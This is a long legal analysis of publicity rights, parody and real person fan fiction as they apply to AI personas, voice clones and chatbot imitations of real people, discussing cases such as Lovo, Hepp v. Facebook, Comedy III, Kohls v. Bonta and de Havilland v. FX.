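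The statute gives claimants only one year to sue, and Lovo had been publicising the voices for longer. Oetken let the claims continue because the software kept producing new clips, each of which might count as a new publication. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot persona, which produces new material every time someone writes to it.

The ruling leaves much undecided, partly because Lovo did not raise a First Amendment defence. The actors filed an amended complaint later that July, and Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) challenged only the copyright claim about training. Before the hearing on that motion, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which liquidates a company, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy*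 (2026), so the actors may collect little even if they win.

### Can a text persona take someone's identity?

A text persona that uses a real name can fall under the right of publicity, because both states' statutes list names. The suit over Grammarly's Expert Review is the most direct test so far, since the feature didn't imitate anyone's voice or face. According to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), users paid $12 a month for software that would display "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name next to short comments on their drafts, such as "Sharpen the opening". Angwin says that she never gave this advice and might disagree with it, and that a user who got a bad grade after following it could blame her.

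Grammarly disabled the feature on the day Angwin sued, as Schneider notes in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. The chief executive of its parent company, Superhuman, has since apologised for the rollout but called the claims baseless, arguing that the feature only credited its sources (interview summarised in Particle.news' *Grammarly CEO Defends Scrapped 'Expert Review' as Attribution, Not Impersonation*). This defence is much less persuasive for comments the software composed about a draft Angwin had never seen than it would be for quotations from her published advice on writing.

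A persona that copies someone's manner but leaves out the name is a harder case. In New York the claim would probably fail. Oetken notes that courts there have consistently dismissed claims over characters with fictitious names, even when the character shares some of the claimant's traits. He distinguished those cases from Lovo's because the statute protects a "voice" as a whole, but it doesn't mention a prose style or a way of giving advice. In California, *White* would give the claimant a common-law argument if enough details pointed to her, but Tony Robbins's companies would have more trouble with a complaint about his coaching style alone. Kozinski's objection applies fully here, because other coaches need to be free to use the same methods.

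### Who makes the commercial use?

Grammarly chose the names, displayed them and charged for the plan that included them. If Expert Review was a commercial use of Angwin's name, Grammarly was clearly the one using it. The situation is different when a subscriber to a general model types in the psychologist's name and asks the model to answer as her. The developer never advertised her, and it charges the same fee whatever the subscriber asks for.

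A claimant could argue that subscribers pay partly because the model can play anyone, so every famous name adds a little to the product's value. But section 3344 requires a knowing use that is directly connected to the commercial purpose, and both seem hard to show when a user supplies the name. The claim is stronger if the developer puts a persona on a menu, gives it a picture or mentions it in advertising. Lovo did something similar when it made Lehrman's cloned voice the default in its software.

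A lawsuit against the music generator Suno may clarify how far companies are responsible when their general-purpose tools use people's identities. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse the company of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes.

Subscribers can also use someone's identity commercially themselves. Oetken observed that Lovo's customers, like Lovo, could be liable under New York law if they used the cloned voices commercially without the actors' written consent. The employee in request 6 faces no such liability, because a private rehearsal is not commercial. A company that builds a paid product on someone else's model, as in request 4, uses the identity commercially whether or not the model's developer does.

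### Does Section 230 block these claims?

Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for what others post, has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity law.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property law. It reasoned that websites would otherwise face different rules in every state (Goldman explains the background in *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims*). Under this reading, Section 230 can block a publicity claim against a website over another person's post.

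The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, had found her photograph in a dating advertisement on Facebook. Judge Hardiman's *Opinion of the Court* (2021) held that her state-law claims fell within the exception. The majority noted that the exception does not mention federal law, although Congress explicitly distinguished federal from state law elsewhere in the statute, and that Facebook had offered no evidence of the confusion it predicted (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity from State Right of Publicity*). Judge Cowen dissented in part and warned of a flood of inconsistent state claims, according to Wilson Elser's *Third Circuit Takes an Anti-Platform View*.

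*Hepp* has the better reading of the text, and most courts outside the Ninth Circuit had already rejected *CCBill*, as Goldman noted in *Section 230 Applies to Publicity Rights Claim*. They include district courts in New Hampshire and New York (*Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023)). Where a company has its headquarters doesn't determine which rule applies to it. Superhuman is based in San Francisco, but Angwin sued it in New York.

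For AI developers, the disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a company that wrote the material itself has no protection under either reading. In a 2026 California case, the website Academia had emailed users that a professor had mentioned their work and invited them to pay to see where. A federal judge refused to apply Section 230 because Academia had turned the professor's name into its own advertisement, Goldman reports in *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230*.

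Another California ruling that year, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerned fraudulent investment ads rather than publicity rights. The judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the decision binds no other court. But if the judge's reasoning holds, the split will mainly concern platforms that host personas made elsewhere.

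### Chatbots that do a person's job

The legal scholars Preminger and Kugler worry about digital copies that take over the work of the people they imitate. *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) gives the example of film extras, whom a studio has no reason to hire again if it owns their likenesses forever. Two early chatbots suggest how copies might also replace people who sell advice.

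Yukun Zhao, a former graduate student of the American psychologist Martin Seligman, led a team in China that built a "virtual Seligman". They trained it on 15 of his books and told him about it only afterwards. Alex Furmansky, an entrepreneur in California, made a chatbot of the psychotherapist Esther Perel from her podcasts and used it to get through a breakup. Both experts tolerated the bots, according to *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People*, a Politico article. Perel's representative added that she had not endorsed the bot or given up her right to sue.

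Neither bot appears to have taken paid work from the person it imitated. Furmansky built his because Perel was not available, and Zhao wanted to reach people in China who struggle to get confidential therapy. Both men said that profit was not their original motive. But other AI companies have since asked Seligman to license his work, so such a product evidently has a market. He turned them down because he did not know or trust them, but made an exception for Zhao, an old friend. A company that sold a Seligman bot anyway would be taking what he had refused to license.

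Zacchini's television audience saw the same act he performed at the fair, but a bot imitating a psychologist gives new answers, which may be worse than hers. Worse answers could make the bot a poor substitute and limit the business she loses, but they would also put bad advice under her name. Seligman passed his bot to friends and family to check its advice, and liked the results. A psychologist who doesn't know that a bot is imitating her can't check its advice.

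According to the Politico article, Seligman and Perel probably could not have shut the bots down. That is a reasonable view of a service run from China, where US law is hard to enforce, but it seems too pessimistic for a company that charges customers in New York or California to talk to a named psychologist.

A model should therefore refuse request 4 as it stands. The company wants to use the psychologist's name to attract customers, she has not agreed, and the bot would offer a version of the service she sells. A notice that she is not involved would deal with impersonation but not with these problems. Her consent would change the answer, but a model cannot check a contract during a conversation, so the developer should ask businesses for proof of permission before they launch such a product.

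The company can still have a useful bot, because nobody owns the ideas in a psychologist's published work. The model can explain her theories while using an invented name or no name. It should credit her with phrases like "she argues in her book that..." and avoid presenting its own advice about a customer's marriage as hers. A general model can also help a subscriber who privately asks how Seligman might look at a problem, because nobody is using his name to sell anything.

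## Parody, satire and the transformative use test

The press conference spoof in request 1 uses a leader's name, office and habits of speech without consent. Even if the user sold it, a right of publicity claim by the leader would almost certainly fail in the United States, because courts there protect much unauthorised imitation. They do so under several doctrines, each developed in response to a different kind of lawsuit.

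### Parody and satire

The standard legal account of parody comes from a copyright case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission. An appeals court ruled against the group because its version was commercial and borrowed too much. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in an opinion by Justice Souter.

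Souter described a parody as a new work that borrows from an earlier one and comments, at least in part, on that work or its author. Satire ridicules the follies of society more generally. A parodist has good reason to copy because mocking a song requires reminding listeners of it, but a satirist could often make the point without borrowing, so a court will want some other justification for the copying. Even a true parody does not win automatically. The U.S. Copyright Office notes in its summary of the case that courts must judge each parody individually, and that a parody's commercial purpose is only one consideration.

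The distinction between parody and satire also applies to people. A spoof in which a head of government blames the weather for a broken promise is a parody of that leader. A sketch in which a famous singer rants about airline fees is satire about airlines, and the singer is there mainly because readers know her. She has slightly stronger grounds for complaint than the leader does, because the writer could have given the rant to anyone.

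### Ridicule of public figures

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister and political campaigner, recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labelled it a parody not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have thought the advertisement described real events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

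The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a publication causes unless the publication contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, as in a defamation case. The Court rejected Falwell's proposed exception for outrageous material, reasoning that political cartoonists have long been cruel and that an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors punish speakers for views they disliked.

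The protection therefore depends on what readers would believe, not on how offensive the material is. Falwell lost even though the *Hustler* advertisement was vile. A polite transcript in which a leader announces a plausible but invented cut to pensions would be much easier to challenge in court, because readers could take it as news. A content filter that scored the two for offensiveness would wrongly rate the advertisement as the greater legal risk.

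*Falwell* concerned a public figure, so it gives less help to someone who publicly mocks a private figure, such as their boss. It also dealt with emotional distress, so it does not settle claims over the commercial value of an identity.

### How the transformative use test works

The California Supreme Court addressed commercial value in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had made a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a long-dead comedy team, and sold prints and T-shirts of it. The company that owned the Stooges' publicity rights sued him. To separate art from merchandise, the court borrowed a test from *Campbell*, where Souter had called a work "transformative" if it added new expression, meaning or message to what it copied.

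A court applying the test goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks that the defendant made an expressive work and not an advertisement for something else.
2. It decides whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of it.
3. To decide that, it compares the imitative elements with the creative ones and sees which predominate. Artistic quality does not count, so a vulgar or clumsy work can pass.
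4. In a close case, it considers whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If the value comes from somewhere else, such as the artist's own skill or reputation, the work will usually pass. If it does come from the fame, the work may still be transformative for other reasons.

Saderup lost because the court, though it acknowledged his skill, found that he had put all of it into a conventional likeness. It thought Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might pass the test, because Warhol used the faces to comment on celebrity itself. The court also reasoned that Saderup's T-shirts competed with the ordinary pictures a celebrity might license, which caricatures rarely do.

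Two years later the same court applied the test in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), and this time the artist's side won. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with albinism and long white hair, sued over a comic book series with the villains Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had the same pale faces and white hair but were half human and half giant worm. The court held that the Winters were only raw material for the characters, and that a fan who wanted a picture of the musicians would find the comics a poor substitute. It also held that a work does not have to be a parody to be transformative. The difference between parody and satire therefore matters much less in publicity cases than in copyright.

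The video game cases came out the other way. Electronic Arts (EA) made college football games whose virtual players had no names but closely matched real students. Sam Keller, a quarterback at Arizona State, found one with his jersey number, height, weight, hair colour and home state. Ryan Hart, a quarterback at Rutgers, found one that similarly matched him. In 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled in *Keller* and *Hart* that EA's use of their likenesses was not transformative, because the games showed the players doing what they had become known for, in the same setting.

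EA pointed out that users could change a player's appearance. The court in *Hart* gave this little weight, because otherwise a company could copy anyone and escape liability by adding an editing menu. Judges dissented in both cases. They wanted to assess each game as a whole, including its stadiums, commentary and millions of possible matches, and thought one realistic player was a small part of a large creative work.

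The dissents have a point, because the result depends heavily on what a court treats as "the work". But the majority approach is more useful for AI models. A model can generate endless new material around any likeness, so if the amount of surrounding content were enough to make a use transformative, every celebrity chatbot would qualify.

### *Rogers* and *Jack Daniel's*

Trademark law has a different test. Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* was about two fictional Italian dancers who had made their living imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued, arguing that the title suggested she was involved. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), a federal appeals court in New York ruled that a title like this violates the Lanham Act only if it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. Fellini's title was relevant and not explicitly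 misleading, so Rogers lost. Courts later extended the test from titles to the contents of expressive works.

The choice of test can decide a case. On the day it ruled for Keller, the same appeals court ruled against Jim Brown, a retired football star whose likeness EA had used in another game. Brown had sued for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, so the court applied *Rogers*. He lost because a realistic likeness was relevant to a football game and EA had not explicitly claimed that he endorsed it. Some courts have also used *Rogers* in right of publicity cases, as Crowell & Moring's *AI and the Right of Publicity* (2023) points out, though the courts in *Keller* and *Hart* declined to.

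The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* test in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sold a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels, shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey and covered in jokes about dog mess. A unanimous Court held that the test does not apply when a company uses someone else's mark as a trademark, meaning to show who makes its own product. VIP had used the Bad Spaniels name and design this way, so the case depended on the ordinary question of whether buyers would be confused. The Court added that the joke still counts in the company's favour at that stage, because people who recognise a parody are unlikely to think that its target made it.

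For AI products, the decision mostly affects what a persona is called. A spoof transcript that names a leader does not use the name as a brand, but a company that launches a companion bot under a singer's name probably does. If so, the company would lose the protection of *Rogers*, however creative the bot's conversations were.

### Applying the tests to a model's output

| What a court asks | Press conference spoof | Bot that plays a star faithfully |
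|---|---|---|
| Would readers take it as fact? (*Falwell*) | No, if the absurdity is plain | Quite possibly, above all if it claims to be the star |
| Does the creative part predominate? (*Comedy III*) | Yes: the events and the lines are invented | Probably not: the resemblance is the attraction |
| Is the name relevant, and free of any explicit false claim? (*Rogers*) | Yes | The test may not apply if the name is the bot's brand |

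A language model's output is not transformative merely because the model invents most of its sentences. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court considered a music game in which players could make lifelike copies of the band No Doubt perform other groups' songs. The court found nothing transformative because the band's members were still shown performing rock music, even though they had never sung those songs. Much the same reasoning would apply to a bot that answers new questions just as a star would.

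This defence weakens as a model gets better at faithful imitation, which puts developers in an odd position. The convincing imitations of politicians in the study by Herbold and colleagues are an impressive result, but they are close to the opposite of what *Comedy III* protects.

Stanford professor Mark Lemley had this test in mind when he doubted that Meta's celebrity chatbots would qualify for protection. He told Reuters that California's law has exceptions for material used to create something entirely new, and that this "doesn't seem to be true here" because the bots simply use the stars' images. "Entirely new" is stricter than the actual test, since the Winter brothers were still recognisable when depicted as worms. Meta could also argue that its bots put Taylor Swift in a new setting, since she isn't famous for flirting with strangers. EA's games did not put Keller in a new setting.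 Still, Lemley is probably right. The bots made no comment on Swift and told no story in which she was one ingredient among several, and labelling a profile "parody" does not make the bot a parody. People talked to the bots because they seemed to be her.

Transformative use is a defence, so it matters only when the person portrayed has a claim. An imitation that fails the test can therefore still be lawful. For example, a senator has no claim against a student who privately rehearses a debate with a faithful imitation of her.

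A model should accept request 1. The spoof comments on the person it imitates, that person holds high office, and the model invents most of what it writes. The spoof is also text, so it lacks the realism of a deepfake. Preminger and Kugler argue that this realism makes existing protections for expressive works too broad for deepfakes. They argue that a realistic replica can replace someone's paid work and also distort the record of what that person has said and done. A comic transcript distorts that record only if readers mistake it for a real one.

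The model can guard against readers mistaking parody for fact by inventing absurd events rather than plausible ones. It can have a political leader announce that the missing budget has turned up behind a sofa, but it should avoid inventing a bribe from a real company, which readers might believe. If the user wants to mock the leader over a real scandal, the model can exaggerate what is already on record without adding new accusations. It doesn't need to soften the ridicule or write a matching spoof of the opposition.

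### The George Carlin special

In January 2024, the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. A voice much like that of Carlin, the American stand-up comedian who died in 2008, told new jokes about current events. The special opened by explaining that the performer was an AI, not Carlin, and compared its work to that of a human impressionist. Carlin's estate sued over copyright and publicity rights, and a spokesperson for the podcast then said that one of its human hosts had written the material.

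The parties settled in April 2024, so no court ruled on the podcast makers' defence. The makers agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

The defence would have been difficult. The disclosure answered the charge of deception, and the jokes were new, but the special barely commented on Carlin. It offered an hour of stand-up to people who wished he were still performing, which is close to a substitute under *Comedy III*. An impressionist, by contrast, usually exaggerates a few traits for a few minutes, and part of the fun is watching another person do it. The estate's case rested partly on a California statute covering dead people, so it is not a direct guide to claims by the living. A living comedian could also object that new stand-up in his voice would compete with his next tour.

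### Whose expression is it?

These defences all protect expression, and courts have usually assumed a human author. When a model writes the lines, the author might be the user, the company that provides the model, or nobody.

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother after her son's suicide. Character.AI's makers asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing conversations with their bots to a player's exchanges with video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument on May 21, 2025. She reasoned that courts protect games and films because of what they express, and that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," as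 Courthouse News quotes her.

Conway's refusal to call chatbot output speech applied only "at this stage", the Free Speech Center at MTSU reports, which left the issue open for later in the case. Some accounts nevertheless read it as a ruling that such output is not speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision unfortunate, and FIRE, a free-speech group, described her analysis as cursory. Her order does not bind other judges. Defendants generally cannot immediately appeal a federal judge's refusal to dismiss a case, and this one settled in January 2026 before Conway or a higher court returned to the question.

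Conway was right to ask for reasons, because a bot's reply to a lonely teenager may not express anything that anyone at the company meant to say. Parody is an easier case because the user picks the target and the premise, reads the result, and decides whether to publish it. That makes the parody the user's expression, just as a cartoon is the cartoonist's, whatever software drew the lines. The argument is weaker for a persona that talks to strangers unsupervised, since nobody chose or approved its words.

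### California's election deepfake laws

Litigation over political deepfakes supports this view of the user as speaker. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It combined real clips of Harris with an AI copy of her voice saying that she was incompetent and "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. He cited the video when he signed one of them, AB 2839, although legislators had introduced it months before the video appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills.

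AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing realistic fake audio or video of candidates that was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, along with some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format. The required disclaimer was too large to fit on Kohls's videos, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

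Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in a passage quoted in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog. The rule for audio-only material stayed in force for the time being, as the docket in Pollard's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) records. He struck down the whole law the following August. His reasons appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025):

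- The law discriminated by content and viewpoint. It punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but left alone fakes that flattered one.
- It discriminated by speaker, with easier rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates who posted fakes of themselves.
- It went well beyond defamation and fraud, because it required only likely harm and let people sue who had suffered none.
- California had narrower options. It could have targeted lies about when and where to vote, limited lawsuits to candidates who were actually harmed, or relied on fact-checking and replies.

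Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in dealing with them. The state had cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and urged people not to vote. The law failed because it also restricted too much other speech. He also held that the compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and that the law was too vague. On vagueness, Kohls's lawyers stress that California could not say whether the Harris video was illegal.

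Kohls did not lose his protection by using an AI voice. Mendez treated the video as Kohls's own political speech, without first asking whether the voice software counted as a speaker.

The other law, AB 2655, was the takedown rule for platforms, and Mendez ruled against it because of Section 230. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble, which had brought their own suits. Mendez did not decide the platforms' First Amendment claims.

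California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. In their March 2026 brief, the challengers defend the decision on AB 2655, but it is unclear whether the appeal also covers AB 2839. There is no sign of a ruling yet.

### Similar laws in other states

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii also struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. The law made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media without a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, challenged the law before the election season began. *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) adopted Mendez's point about killing the joke and found that education and targeted replies were less restrictive alternatives. Unlike California's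 law, Hawaii's also covered flattering fakes, but the court thought this would make little difference in practice because candidates would not sue over fakes that won them votes.

In Montana, former state senator Dan Bartel sent out printed mailers with AI-generated pictures of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). Opponents filed complaints under a 2025 law that restricts deceptive AI media in the 60 days before an election. One told the Daily Montanan that the mailer was simply false (*Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*). In August 2026, a day before a court hearing, the state's election regulator changed position and accepted that the mailers were protected satire, according to Bartel's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana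 Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. The following month, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the political action committee accused of breaking the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Her injunction was based on concerns about viewpoint discrimination, according to Manney's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026).

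Minnesota's 2023 law has survived so far on procedural grounds, in two decisions that did not settle whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because Mary Franson, a state legislator who had sued alongside Kohls, had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). In a separate challenge by X, a judge rejected the company's Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law, which requires intent to harm a candidate or influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

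A developer that wants to prevent deceptive imitation but allow satire has to write a rule that separates the two, which California, Hawaii and Montana failed to do. Its model then has to apply that rule in seconds.

### Can a model tell parody from a pretext?

People who want to deceive have a reason to call their work parody, and a model has no access to a user's motives. The election cases suggest that even people with far more information struggle to tell parody from deception. Montana's regulator reversed its position on the same mailers within months, and California's lawyers could not classify the video that had made their law famous. Readers have also mistaken sincere satire, such as Babylon Bee articles, for news. Fact-checkers have reviewed the site's articles, and some of its joke headlines have later come true.

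A model therefore does better to judge the output than to guess the user's motive. The right test, drawn from *Falwell*, is whether an ordinary reader who saw the output without the prompt would take it as a report of something that happened. The New Hampshire robocall clearly fails. It contained no joke, and someone who believed it might have lost the chance to vote. Kohls's video passes because no candidate would call herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement.

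O'Brien's plans for Hawaii include an easy case and a difficult one. She wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", which is clearly a joke about his own law. She also wanted to post one of Donald Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat. People who follow politics would laugh, but a voter scrolling past might well believe it, and an endorsement can change votes.

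In doubtful cases, the model can propose a change that keeps the joke and removes the risk, such as a more ridiculous endorsement speech. A satirist will often accept the change or explain why the deadpan version is funnier. A user who insists that the result must look genuine, or says that it has to convince a particular relative, has more or less admitted that the parody is a pretext. The model will turn away some good satire this way, because deadpan humour depends on being nearly believable. Refusing to write text prevents few hoaxes, so the model should lean towards helping with it. The exceptions are fakes that people could act on before anyone corrects them, such as a false polling date or an invented emergency order, even if the user calls them parody.

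## Fan fiction about real people

Most fiction about celebrities doesn't mock anyone. The fan in request 2 wants a romance about a pop group because they like the group, so the story can't be defended as parody. It is probably lawful anyway, and many thousands of people already write similar stories without a model's help.

Real person fiction, or RPF, is fan fiction about real people, usually celebrities such as musicians, actors, athletes, YouTubers and reality show contestants. Writers usually take a celebrity's public persona from interviews, documentaries and music videos, and invent the rest. Some stories follow the celebrity's real career, while others keep only the names and personalities and invent a different life, such as one in which the members of a band run a bakery. Romances between two celebrities are especially popular. In another common form, the celebrity falls in love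 with the reader, whom the narrator calls "you".

Fan fiction about real people can reach a very large audience. *Heat Waves*, a romance about the Minecraft YouTubers Dream and GeorgeNotFound, came out in instalments between October 2020 and January 2021. It drew millions of views, became one of the most liked works on its archive and helped popularise the song it is named after.

### Archives and customs

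*Heat Waves* appeared on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-commercial archive that accepts almost any fan work. Under AO3's *Content Policy*, in force since November 2024, writing RPF is never harassment in itself, even if a character based on a real person dies. According to AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), the site also accepts RPF that is explicit, unflattering, or about people who are not well known. More than 15% of the complaints moderators receive each year are about material that offends someone but breaks no rule, and RPF is one of the main examples.

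AO3's limits concern a story's effects outside the fiction. Authors may not reveal private information about a real person, such as the legal name behind a pseudonym, or call for anyone to harm that person in real life. They also may not impersonate anyone, but clearly marked fiction does not count as impersonation. Moderators may treat a violent or degrading story as harassment if the author deliberately brings it to the subject's attention, for example by using the site's gift feature.

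FanFiction.net, which is older than AO3, has long excluded stories about living celebrities, but Wattpad, a commercial site, has hosted many. Anna Todd's *After* began there as a romance about Harry Styles of the band One Direction, and Todd changed the names when a publisher bought it.

The gift rule reflects a wider fan custom of keeping stories away from the people in them. Many writers don't tag celebrities when they share a story on social media, and they object when a talk show host reads one aloud to its subject. Writers on AO3 can also restrict a story to people with accounts. These practices work fairly well for a story with two hundred readers, but they could not have kept one as widely read as *Heat Waves* from its subjects.

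### The dispute among fans

Fans have long argued about real person fiction (RPF). The legal scholar Lantagne (2016), in *When Real People Become Fictional*, notes that some enthusiastic readers and writers of other fan fiction object to stories about real people. Unlike a fictional character, a singer can come across a love scene about herself and feel humiliated, and her objection would not be enough to get the story removed from the fan fiction site AO3.

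Defenders reply that the character is a public persona that the celebrity built for an audience. Novelists and screenwriters also invent conversations for living people, usually for money and for much larger audiences. The Gnovis Blog's *Real Person Fiction* (2013), an essay from Georgetown University, compares RPF to tabloids, but with more narrative and less basis in fact. The comparison is slightly unfair to RPF, because tabloid publishers want readers to believe their stories.

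The defence is convincing for mild romances about famous people, but much weaker for explicit stories and for stories about little-known people who have never offered the public a persona. The critics' best point is that a story may hurt its subject, but the custom of discretion addresses this better than a ban would. A singer who never sees a story loses little from it, whereas a ban would end a hobby many people enjoy.

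### Why such stories are usually lawful

The most influential defence of fiction about real people is a concurring opinion in *Guglielmi v. Spelling-Goldberg Productions* (1979), a Supreme Court of California case. In 1975 the ABC network showed *Legend of Valentino: A Romantic Fiction*, a largely invented film about the silent film star Rudolph Valentino, who had died in 1926. Valentino's nephew sued, claiming that the film violated Valentino's right of publicity. The court ruled against him only because, under California law at the time, that right had ended with Valentino's death.

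Chief Justice Rose Bird would have ruled against the nephew even if the right had survived. She took his arguments in turn:

- The film was fiction. Bird replied that the Constitution protects fiction as fully as fact, since novels often comment on society better than reports do.
- The producers made money from it. So do newspapers, and they keep their protection.
- The producers could have told the story without Valentino's name. Bird thought that if authors had to prove to a court that they needed a real person, many would avoid real people altogether.
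- The producers knew the story was false. Bird answered that every writer of fiction knows this, and that a work presented as fiction doesn't pretend otherwise.

Two justices joined her opinion. A fourth, Justice Newman, agreed with her principles and added that they would apply equally if the celebrity were alive and suing. Four of the seven justices therefore supported those principles, although this part of the reasoning was not the court's holding.

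Bird suggested, however, that the result might differ for a "Rudolph Valentino's Cookbook" whose recipes had nothing to do with him, because his name would then serve only to sell the book. She also left defamation and privacy claims open. In a footnote, she acknowledged older New York decisions that had allowed living people to sue over heavily fictionalised accounts of their lives, under the state's statute on using names for trade. That statute is a poor fit for a free story on a non-commercial archive, but the New York decisions are a reason not to treat California's approach as the rule everywhere.

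Living people have since brought similar cases. Jeffrey Sarver, an army sergeant who had served in Iraq, claimed that the bomb disposal expert in *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. In *Sgt. Jeffrey Sarver v. Nicolas Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment fully protected the film. But part of its reasoning would not help a fan writing about a pop group, which has built a marketable identity. The court stressed that Sarver had never tried to build one, and contrasted him with people who had, such as Paris Hilton, whose image and catchphrase Hallmark had put on a greeting card.

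In *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (California Court of Appeal, 2018), the Hollywood star Olivia de Havilland sued over *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. The producers had not asked her permission. The trial judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that the producers had tried to make the portrayal as realistic as possible and so had not transformed her likeness.

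The appeals court reversed, pointing out that under the trial judge's reasoning, the more accurate a film about a real person was, the easier it would be to sue over. Producers who invented details would, the court added, face a different lawsuit for getting the facts wrong. It held that a person portrayed in a book, film, play or television show has no right to control or veto the portrayal, and that producers who buy "life rights" do so for convenience or to avoid being sued. The US Supreme Court declined to hear de Havilland's appeal, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes.

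The case mattered to fans. AO3's parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, joined a brief supporting FX, while SAG-AFTRA supported de Havilland.

A publicity claim against the fan would very probably fail. The romance is a written story with an invented plot, and the fan charges nothing for it. The pop group would be in every scene, whereas de Havilland's character took up only 4.2% of *Feud*, as the court emphasised. But Valentino had a central role too, as the hero of the film Bird defended.

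### When a story defames someone

A story can still damage a reputation. The plaintiff in *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, a 1979 California Court of Appeal case, was Paul Bindrim, a psychologist who ran "nude marathon" group therapy. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell joined a session after signing an agreement not to write about it. Two months later she had a novel contract with a $150,000 advance. The book, *Touching*, featured a nude therapy group led by "Dr. Simon Herford", a fat psychiatrist with long white hair, whereas Bindrim was clean-shaven with short hair.

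Bindrim had taped the real sessions, so the jury could compare them with the book. In one scene Herford uses obscene language to tell a minister to drag his wife to the next marathon. On the tape, Bindrim discusses the wife's reluctance fairly gently. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand the character to be Bindrim, "acting as described". It upheld the jury's finding that readers could, and awarded him $50,000 from Mitchell and her publisher, Doubleday, plus $25,000 in punitive damages from Doubleday. Doubleday was at fault only for allowing a paperback edition after Bindrim's lawyer had complained.

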